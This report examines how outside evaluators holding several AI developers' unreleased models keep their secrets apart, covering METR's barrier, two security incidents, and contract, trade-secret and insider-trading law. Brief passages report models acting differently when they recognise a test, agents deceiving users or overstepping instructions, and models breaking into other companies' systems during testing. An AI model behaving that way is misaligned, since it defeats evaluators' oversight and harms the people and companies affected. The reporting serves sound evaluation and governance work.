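# Information barriers for outside evaluators with access to several AI developers' unreleased models

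## What do outside evaluators see at competing AI developers, and what is an information barrier?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. Before they release a new model, they often let outside organisations test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or making biological weapons. These evaluators may be nonprofits, private firms or government institutes. There are few of them, and several work with competing developers, so one organisation can hold the secrets of rival companies. Banks, audit firms and law firms have long been in the same position. They usually deal with it by setting up an information barrier, a set of arrangements that stops information held by one part of an organisation from reaching the other parts.

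In a pilot in early 2026, a single evaluator received confidential material from four competing developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together between 16 February and 16 March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each also supplied nonpublic information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the evidence included details of the models' architecture and of incidents that companies had reported to METR in private. In a separate project, one METR researcher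 worked inside Anthropic for weeks with access to its internal systems.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise anything about themselves, and until they approved material for publication they could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR noted a redaction only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgment. It says the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions except in the places it marks. METR did not mark the removal of some interesting supporting detail, so it knows more about the four companies than it has published, and readers cannot tell how much more.

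### Who has access, for how long and how deep

METR has also worked with Amazon. METR's access continued after the pilot, and it has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

The largest government counterpart is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023. It has over 100 technical staff and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere under wider agreements with the British government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so all of this depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and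 Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had checked them. The US government dropped the request within weeks, but *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the institute.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. (It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because a presidential order of September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.) In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements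 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, so access can extend well beyond the center's own staff. An executive order of June 2026 extends access further. Participating developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" receive them, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

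Among private evaluators, Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, says it has worked with all frontier developers on pre-release tests. Irregular, a security firm, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and later ran a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. SecureBio tests for biological risk, and its clients include OpenAI.

Most of the known access periods are short. miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked them. The British institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and worked on it for three. Many developers publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical, but they compare poorly with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose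 AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. METR designed its pilot as a review of a company that it can repeat at intervals, whether or not a release is near. That gives an evaluator more time, but it also means the evaluator nearly always holds confidential information.

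The depth of access also varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole system, so the evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity and fine-tune it (train it further). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a somewhat richer version, with early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), selected internal results, the chain of thought for some testers, and models with fewer safety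 measures where the test calls for them.

The argument for deeper access is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. That experiment requires permission to edit the model's reasoning. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model voiced such awareness only 0.8% of the time. Apollo earns its money from evaluations and has an interest in the conclusion, but an evaluator limited to reading outputs probably could not have found either result.

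The access that improves an evaluation also makes a leak more harmful. Charnock and colleagues note that next-word probabilities, which help an evaluator measure abilities precisely, can also let someone work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get around those filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably contain these risks, partly with tools such as secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an evaluator can test a model without being able to copy it. They concede that these tools are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale. The tools would also protect the model more than the test results, which the evaluator has to know in order to report them.

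### What can leak, and who could use it

METR (2026) sorts its data by sensitivity. Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning and the keys that give access to them rank near the top, and details of architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents rank above them. The list below is fuller and gives an example of each type.

- That a model exists. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the AI Security Institute had received the newest models of four named companies before release. The minister replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no running commentary on models under test. Even a denial can inform: an evaluator that admits to having no access to one model invites the conclusion that it has access to another.
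- Its release date. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Anyone who had heard about the first date could have made a fair guess at the second.
- Its capabilities. METR had preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the public could try it.
- Its reasoning text. All four companies in the pilot gave METR the raw chain of thought. A competitor could study such text or train its own model on it.
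- Its architecture and training methods. METR learned enough about the structure of each company's best model to conclude that it could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It also obtained statements that the companies had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible.
- Internal incidents. Companies told METR privately about cases in which their AI agents had deceived users or overstepped their instructions.
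- Access credentials. In March 2026 a thief took a key from a METR researcher's server and used up credits worth about $600,000. The key opened only public models. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards.

A rival developer gains most from the technical items, but it can also learn from a careless comparison. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR asks staff to avoid remarks such as that no company has anything close to being able to do a given task. A developer that hears this from someone who has seen several unreleased models learns roughly where the others stand, and may conclude that it can wait.

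Investors can use cruder information. Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and an unexpectedly strong or weak test result, or a delayed launch, might be material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. Securities law restricts trading on it. Even less information is enough to be useful on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a release date. One well-placed person's bet can move the price and so reveal what that person knows. METR lists forecasting on these markets, on subjects where staff may have inside knowledge, among the easy mistakes to make.

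A leak to the press mostly damages reputations, and it would most likely concern an incident. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unintended internet access during Irregular's test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that another company's systems had been breached. Meta had disclosed the matter itself. If an evaluator's employee had leaked it instead, Meta would have lost control over the timing and wording, though the public might well have been glad to know. In this one case, the developer's interest in secrecy can conflict with everyone else's interest.

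Attackers want credentials, models without safeguards, and knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards on other models. Britain's AI Security Institute has held material of the last kind, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it nonpublic tools and details of their safeguards. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models, which suggests that an evaluator's access to developers' models can make it a target.

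Know-how is harder to trace because it can spread without anyone copying a file. A researcher who discovers at one developer which kind of prompt brings out a hidden ability will naturally try it at the next, and that developer may learn the technique by watching the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with several clients could unintentionally pass on tacit knowledge this way. People also take know-how with them when they change jobs. The British institute's senior technical staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nothing about the labour market suggests that people move only in that direction. But experience with many models is a large part of an evaluator's value, so a rule that stopped all of this learning would also make the tests worse.

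Whichever way a secret escapes, the evaluator stands to lose its access, because developers mostly grant it voluntarily and can withdraw it.

### What an information barrier is

An information barrier consists of rules, physical separation and technical controls that keep confidential information held by one part of an organisation from the other parts. Older texts call it a "Chinese wall". For example, an evaluator testing one model for Google and another for OpenAI would use separate teams that cannot open each other's files or overhear each other's meetings. It would also make sure that a manager who supervises both teams does not pass information between them. METR uses the term "information barrier" for its own controls, under which only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. A barrier separates people, so it cannot work if the same specialist has to test both models.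 An industry-wide report like METR's has a similar difficulty, since somebody must draw on what all four companies supplied.

An information barrier is easily confused with a confidentiality agreement, which is a promise to the client. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require a tester to hold OpenAI's information "in strict confidence" and to use it only for the work in hand. That information includes unreleased models, their outputs and even the terms of the contract. The tester must also set up procedures against unauthorised use or disclosure, but the excerpts do not specify them. A researcher could make such promises to four developers at once and know all four developers' secrets. The agreement gives OpenAI grounds for complaint if she discloses its information, whereas a barrier is meant to limit how much she knows in the first place.

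Cybersecurity keeps outsiders out. Strong logins and network defences might have stopped the thief who took METR's key, but they don't stop an authorised colleague from reading the wrong folder. Cybersecurity and information barriers overlap in practice, because if few employees can reach a secret, an intruder who takes over one employee's account probably can't reach it either.

An evaluator's independence, meaning its freedom from influence over its findings, is separate from its ability to keep secrets, so one that leaks nothing may still write what its clients like to read. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It admits that it has left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment, and that its working relationships with the companies have shaped other judgments.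 OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and reviews their publications before they appear. None of these practices reveals a developer's information to a rival, but some arrangements raise concerns about both independence and secrecy. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the American center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises concern about political pressure on the results, and the new reporting line may also let more people see what the developers have handed over.

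## How do evaluators keep developers' secrets apart today, and has it worked?

Of the evaluators described so far, METR has published the fullest account of how it keeps developers' secrets apart. The other evaluators' published rules mostly concern their independence or the contents of their reports. METR has also described two security incidents from 2026, and the information barrier failed in one of them.

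### How METR's barrier works

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which means that only the people on a project can see it. The levels cover information about models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. This broad scope makes sense because METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on some of the same developers. Each document and chat channel has its level as a prefix. Employees can't share a document outside METR without first marking it for external sharing, and METR centrally controls who belongs to each channel.

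When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use whenever they discuss the model. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model, and METR's testing platform blocks everyone else from reading the transcripts. The same few people know which developer made the model, what it can do and when the evaluation will take place. METR shares methods, test tasks and general infrastructure more freely among its staff, and it eventually publishes much of that work.

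METR also makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation. Normally, the core team can read its analysis code, and its agents (the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task) are public. METR doesn't explain why it needs the copy, but researchers often have to adapt such code to a new model, and a colleague who saw the changes could probably guess that a new model had arrived, and perhaps how it differed from the last one.

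Researchers use a model's codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Someone who never says the real name at work is less likely to say it by accident elsewhere.

METR also tells its staff not to confirm that it lacks access to a model. If a journalist asks whether METR has the newest models of four companies, and it has only one of them, an employee who truthfully answers "no" three times and "no comment" once reveals which one it has. Staff therefore have to decline every such question, even when an honest answer would do no harm by itself, and METR gives them standard replies to use.

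METR warns against forecasting on prediction markets for a similar reason. If a researcher who regularly forecasts release dates suddenly stops forecasting one company's, attentive readers may guess why. Staff would probably do best to avoid the subject of release dates altogether. METR also warns that a meeting's title can appear on the screen outside the room, and that people next door can hear through a thin wall.

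When staff comment on developers, they should rely only on public information and say so. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component that METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model stronger than another's on general tests of autonomy. They should avoid sweeping judgments about a company, except in official communications. Such judgments may draw on everything the speaker knows, including what she learned in confidence, while a listener can check a specific remark against a public document.

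New METR employees practise responding to sensitive questions live in individual training sessions. METR also checks backgrounds and references before it hires. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated channel, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews their causes. It deliberately praises people who handle secrets carefully, presumably because employees who expect only blame will hide mistakes.

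METR says these measures mainly address leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. They also offer some protection against a disloyal employee, since they limit how much each person knows. A researcher on an evaluation still has legitimate access to its secrets and could reveal them from memory, but METR's technical controls make it harder to take copies. Most services accept logins only from approved computers, certain sensitive files open only on authorised devices, and monitoring software checks for unauthorised access to data.

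METR takes security advice from outside experts and arranges tests and audits at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common credential for companies that store other people's data. In a Type I examination, an auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. Only a Type II examination tests whether they worked over a period of months.

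METR's barrier applies to each evaluation separately, so it does little to keep developers' secrets apart when one person works on several evaluations. The published account is high-level and mentions no rule against testing an OpenAI model one month and a Google model the next, no waiting period between the two, and no rule for managers who oversee both. METR may have such rules internally, but strict separation would be difficult. It lists 27 technical staff and has worked with five developers, so permanently separate teams would have five or six people each.

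This gap becomes more important as evaluators move into developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR had therefore studied failures of internal control at two rivals within half a year. Charnock and colleagues say that knowing how a company's engineers approach security problems, or where its systems are weak, is tacit knowledge that could benefit a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised outside reviewers ongoing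 access, with desks and company laptops.

### What other evaluators and developers publish

AEF-1 is the nearest thing evaluators have to a common standard. It comes from a network of independent evaluation organisations, introduced in Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it follows the standard by asking for enough access to test a model properly and stating in its report if it didn't get it. It also says it discloses its funding, accepts none that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and conclusions.

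AEF-1 also has a part on protecting sensitive information, which SecureBio applies to what it makes public. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and developers' protected intellectual property from its published reports. A developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It describes no limits on who inside SecureBio can see a client's information, and no measures to keep that information from the team on another client's project.

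SecureBio has stricter rules for its own secrets. It keeps some test tasks entirely to itself and puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to check for leaks. It gives developers summary scores, so they can't train a model on the individual tasks. SecureBio has a direct interest in enforcing these rules because the test would lose its value if a developer obtained the tasks. Apart from the fear of losing both clients, it has less reason to protect one client's secrets from another.

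Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) comes closer to describing a barrier. Apollo tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. Apollo says it does this because some of its research could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but limiting access should also keep one client's information away from staff who work for another. Apollo invites third parties concerned about their secrets to ask for details of its security programme, so an evaluator that publishes little may have told its clients more.

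Developers could require barriers by contract. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published do not mention separate teams, but two of their provisions affect an evaluator that works for several companies. One makes results that a tester creates or discovers with an unreleased model part of OpenAI's confidential information. Read literally, this would include a new method for drawing out a hidden ability. A tester who found one while working on an unreleased OpenAI model could probably not use it in paid work for Anthropic, at least until OpenAI had released the model. The provision would be hard to obey and harder to enforce, because people can reuse this kind of know-how without noticing.

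The other provision exempts information that the evaluator can show it developed independently, through people who had no access to OpenAI's secrets. That gives an evaluator a practical reason to keep a barrier and good records, because if OpenAI accused it of reusing a secret, it could show that the people who invented the method had never worked on OpenAI's models. Under the same excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay covered as long as they remain trade secrets. The field moves so fast that most information about an unreleased model will be worthless to rivals well before the two years are up.

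The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, does not discuss how evaluators should keep different developers' secrets apart in its 2025 report on outside assessments. It asks assessors for "security readiness", which means showing that they can handle data strictly, honour confidentiality agreements and control access before they receive anything privileged. It also says developers should provide only the minimum information necessary, which limits what any later leak could contain. The report mentions METR and Apollo and notes that few organisations can do this work. Several members' secrets will therefore often end up with the same evaluator.

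OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how to design tests and report them but, again, not how to keep developers' secrets apart. According to the playbook, OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on how to get the strongest performance out of its models. This opens a new channel for know-how, because some of those evaluators also test rival models, and parts of the guidance may work on those models too. OpenAI presumably accepts this because an evaluator that couldn't draw out a model's full ability would underestimate its dangers.

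Guidance from government institutes also focuses on what evaluators should publish. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency, except for dangerous test data and methods of defeating safeguards. Employees of the British and American institutes must follow general civil service rules on official information and financial interests.

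Rules about financial interests mostly protect an evaluator's independence, but they can also discourage the misuse of secrets, because an employee who owns shares in a developer has a reason to exploit what she learns. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Taken literally, the rule would let an employee with shares in Google's parent company test an unreleased OpenAI model, even though an unexpectedly strong result could move Google's share price. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on material nonpublic information, and it counts bets on prediction markets as investments. A restricted list suits an organisation with many clients in one industry, because it can cover a developer's competitors as well as the developer.

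### What METR's two security incidents show

In March 2026, someone stole METR's key through an application that a researcher was running on a personal server, well away from any sensitive project. A flaw had disabled the application's login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. The thief used the key for three weeks. METR says it did not notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd errors, and because the developer had supplied the credits for free, so there was no bill or natural spending limit.

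In this case the outer defences failed, but restrictions inside METR limited the damage, as an information barrier should. The key gave access only to public models because the researcher who held it had no access to unreleased models or confidential information. This is only one case, though, and luck played a part. If a researcher on a confidential evaluation had made the same mistake, the server might have held a key with greater access. The slow discovery is also worrying, because METR took three weeks to stop very heavy use, and an intruder who read only a few transcripts would be much harder to detect.

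In the second incident, the barrier itself failed. METR had a database meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data by mistake. In May 2026, a flaw in METR's public website for viewing transcripts made unpublished data in the database accessible to outsiders. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR fixed it and paid a reward.

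Hackers were probing METR's systems at about the same time. They had tried the vulnerable component in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained anything nonpublic. After the tip that hackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including this component. It turned the component back on a few days later, still unaware of the flaw, but the hackers did not return to it.

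The flaw in the website was an ordinary cybersecurity problem, but putting the data in the wrong place would have breached the barrier even if the database had never been connected to the internet. METR deliberately makes less sensitive data easy for its researchers to use, so colleagues who weren't involved in the evaluation could presumably have opened the files. METR describes what the attackers did in some detail, and a developer worried about theft would find the account fairly reassuring. It doesn't say whether any colleague read the data, which a developer worried about its rivals would also want to know.

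Mistakes like this may be the most common way for a barrier to fail. Access rules depend on labels and locations, so if someone puts a secret file in an open folder, the software will let everyone read it even though it is working as intended. A regular search for misplaced sensitive data might have caught the error, but METR's codenames and training would not have, because they address what people say.

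METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire an engineer. It has moved its public applications to separate systems, made its access keys expire sooner, narrowed some permissions and extended its logging of database queries. Most of these changes protect against outside attackers. The narrower permissions and fuller logs should also help prevent or detect snooping by staff, but METR's list of changes does not include a routine check for misplaced data.

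### Would anyone know if an evaluator had leaked?

No publicly known failure in model testing involved a secret passing from one developer to another. Both of METR's incidents involved outsiders trying to get in. Charnock and colleagues discuss the danger of such leaks and how to prevent them, but their examples are bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and patent lawsuits, and they cite no case involving an AI evaluator. In the Irregular case, which Willison (2026) also covers in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the evaluator failed to contain a model, but no one has reported that a rival learned a secret. The closest parallel is a breach at Mercor, a data supplier to AI companies. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, traces unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model to that breach.

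A lack of known leaks is weak evidence that evaluators keep secrets well. The developer that owns a secret can't see what happens inside the evaluator or its rivals. A rival that receives the secret benefits from it and has little reason to complain. If the secret slipped out in a casual remark, both the rival and the employee who made the remark may not realise that it came from confidential work. Even a developer that suspects a leak will have other explanations to consider, since its own employees may be able to move directly to competitors, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

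Inspection could make up for some of this, but little takes place. METR pays consultants to test its security, and developers may ask their own questions before they grant access. No independent supervisor routinely examines evaluators' barriers and publishes the findings. The public knows about the failures at METR and Irregular because METR and Meta chose to disclose them. METR made its disclosure on 31 August, more than three months after the second incident. Several of the companies it works with had seen the text beforehand and prompted minor changes of wording.

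*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that evaluators depend on the goodwill of a small group of companies. An evaluator that admitted to one leak could lose its access to every developer. That risk encourages evaluators to be careful, and it may well be the strongest protection that developers have today. But it also encourages them to conceal leaks, because they face consequences only for those that people discover. METR disclosed two near misses despite this incentive, which counts in its favour.

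A record with no known leaks would prove little, as a rough calculation shows. The British and American institutes have together reported work on about 70 models or evaluations. Suppose that 70 evaluations had produced no known leaks, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of causing a leak. If every leak came to light, the probability of such a record would be (1 − *p*)^70, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4%, so the record would be good evidence against leak rates above about 4%. If only one leak in ten came to light, the same record would be good evidence only against leak rates above about 42%.

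Nobody knows the detection rate, and it may be close to zero for know-how. METR's log of slips would be better evidence because it includes mistakes that caused no visible harm, but METR has not released any figures from it.

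## What law binds an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets?

An evaluator that misuses a developer's secret may face legal action from the developer, financial regulators or competition authorities, and a government tester may also face criminal charges. But nearly all of this law applies only after someone has disclosed or exploited a secret. No law in force in 2026 appears to require a private AI evaluator to keep its work for different developers apart. How much the law protects a developer therefore depends on whether anyone discovers the misuse and what they must then prove.

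### Contracts and trade secrets

A developer's first resort is to sue under its confidentiality contract with the evaluator. The developer must show that the evaluator agreed to protect certain information and then disclosed it or used it for a purpose the contract does not allow. To win more than token damages, the developer must also prove its losses, which is difficult when a rival has only gained a better idea of how strong the developer's next model will be. A court can order the evaluator to stop, but that helps only if the secret has not yet spread. The developer usually can't sue the rival under the contract because the rival didn't sign it.

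Trade-secret law can make the rival liable as well as the evaluator. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. It must also show misappropriation, which includes disclosing or using a secret in breach of a duty to protect it. A rival that receives the secret is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of the breach. Courts can forbid further use and award damages, plus up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious misuse. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate theft.

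The reasonable-measures requirement gives developers a legal reason to care about an evaluator's barrier. If a developer shares details of its architecture without asking who will see them, a rival's lawyers may later argue that it never treated those details as secret.

The developer also carries most of the burden of proof. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial between two technology companies because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. In AI, a rival can often say that it found a method itself, because many researchers look for the same things, such as a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities.

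Know-how gets even less legal protection. The American statute does not let a judge bar someone from a new job merely because of what she knows, and the EU's trade-secrets directive does not restrict employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work. A researcher may therefore usually use the testing skills she gained at one developer when she works with the next.

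### Trading shares on a developer's secret

In ordinary insider trading, an executive trades her company's shares on secret information and so deceives its shareholders, to whom she owes a duty. An evaluator's employee may owe those shareholders no duty. She can still be liable under American law through the misappropriation theory, which holds that she deceives the source of the information.

The Supreme Court accepted this theory in 1997, in the prosecution of the lawyer James O'Hagan. LexPlug's *United States v. O'Hagan* recounts that in July 1988 the British company Grand Metropolitan hired O'Hagan's firm, Dorsey & Whitney, for a possible takeover of Pillsbury. O'Hagan did no work on the deal, but he learned of it, bought Pillsbury shares and options, and made more than $4.3 million. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but he had secretly used information that belonged to his firm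 and its client while pretending to be loyal to them. The equivalent at an evaluator would be a researcher who trades on information about a colleague's project.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can sue a trader for a penalty of up to three times the profit, and the Justice Department can prosecute. Either agency must show that the information was material and nonpublic, and that the trader knowingly breached a duty to its source. Under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality creates such a duty. In 2009 a federal judge held that a promise of confidentiality was not enough without a promise not to use the information. An appeals court set that decision aside without settling the point. The dispute would hardly help an evaluator bound by OpenAI's published terms, which contain both promises.

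Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes this more pressing. Google, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses besides their frontier models, so one disappointing test result might not matter much to their shareholders. But Anthropic earns nearly all its money from its models. If a tester learned that its next model was much weaker than investors expected and sold Anthropic shares, she would be doing roughly what O'Hagan did.

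Suppose instead that the disappointing model was OpenAI's. OpenAI has no listed shares, but she could buy Anthropic's. Using one company's secret to trade another's shares is called "shadow trading", and its legality is less certain. The SEC's first such case was against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016 he learned that a larger company was about to buy Medivation. The deal was likely to raise the value of similar companies, and he bought options on one of them, Incyte. He bought them seven minutes after an email confirming the acquisition, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look*.

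The SEC argued that Panuwat had breached duties he owed Medivation under its insider-trading policy, under a confidentiality agreement that barred him from using its information for personal benefit, and as an employee trusted with its secrets. According to the law firm Proskauer, the jury deliberated for little more than two hours before finding him liable in April 2024. The judge imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, three times his profit.

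An appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026 and has apparently not ruled yet. Much of the hearing concerned the wording of Medivation's policy, which prohibited trading in "another publicly traded company" and listed examples such as competitors and suppliers. Panuwat's lawyers said the list was complete and Incyte was not on it. *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that one judge found the SEC's reading a "stretch" and another was sceptical of the defence. Akin thinks a new trial is probably the most Panuwat can hope for. If he loses, this will be the first federal appeals court to recognise shadow trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

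The tester who buys Anthropic shares would have a weaker defence than Panuwat. Panuwat could argue that Medivation and Incyte made different drugs for different cancers, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products to the same customers. A contract that allows OpenAI's information to be used only for the work in hand also leaves little room to dispute which companies it covers. An evaluator can remove most of the remaining doubt by naming every developer, and each developer's main suppliers and investors, in its trading policy.

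### Betting on model releases

Prediction markets let people profit from smaller secrets. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes several accounts on the betting site Polymarket that bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. OpenAI later fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, the data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events, in 60 accounts, since March 2023. These are only suspicions, based partly on the accounts' age and trading history.

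The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, applies a fraud rule modelled on the one used against O'Hagan. Its enforcement director has said that the agency will pursue only people who tip or trade with misappropriated information. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling* gives his example of a farmer, who may trade on what he observes about his own harvest. An evaluator testing an unreleased OpenAI model is in a different position, because OpenAI's terms make the results OpenAI's confidential information.

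The case closest to an evaluator's position began on 27 May 2026, when prosecutors and the CFTC charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. They allege that he looked up confidential data on the year's most popular searches, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made around $1.2 million. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) points out that the complaint relies heavily on the order in which he opened the data and placed his bets. An evaluator that logs who reads which results could supply the same kind of evidence.

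Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. Both fraud charges have a weak point. Wire fraud requires the information to be property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the company featured them on its homepage. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that confidential information now counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business and its misuse causes commercial harm. A model's test results would very likely have that economic value. For a release date, prosecutors would probably have to argue, as they do about Google's search rankings, that a surprise launch is worth money.

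A commodities fraud charge doesn't depend on whether the secret is property, but it requires the bet to be a "swap", a contract that depends on an event with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Sidley doubts that bets on Google's search rankings qualify, because the rankings mostly affect Google's own revenue. A major model release can move the shares of several companies, so a bet on one fits the definition better.

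No court had settled either question for bets like these by early December. In April, the government brought the first prediction-market case, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier accused of using classified knowledge of the raid to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. His lawyers object that "criminal courts are not laboratories where prosecutors can test new ideas" (Van Voris, 2026). Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that he is due to stand trial in New York with the swap question still open.

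The soldier also faces a charge under the "Eddie Murphy rule", which prohibits trading on confidential government information and would apply to staff at the American testing center. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) says this is the first time anyone has used the rule. In June the CFTC proposed a separate rule under which it would consider the risk of leaks and insider misuse when it reviews a contract, which might eventually reduce the number of markets on release dates.

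### When a shared evaluator becomes a channel between rivals

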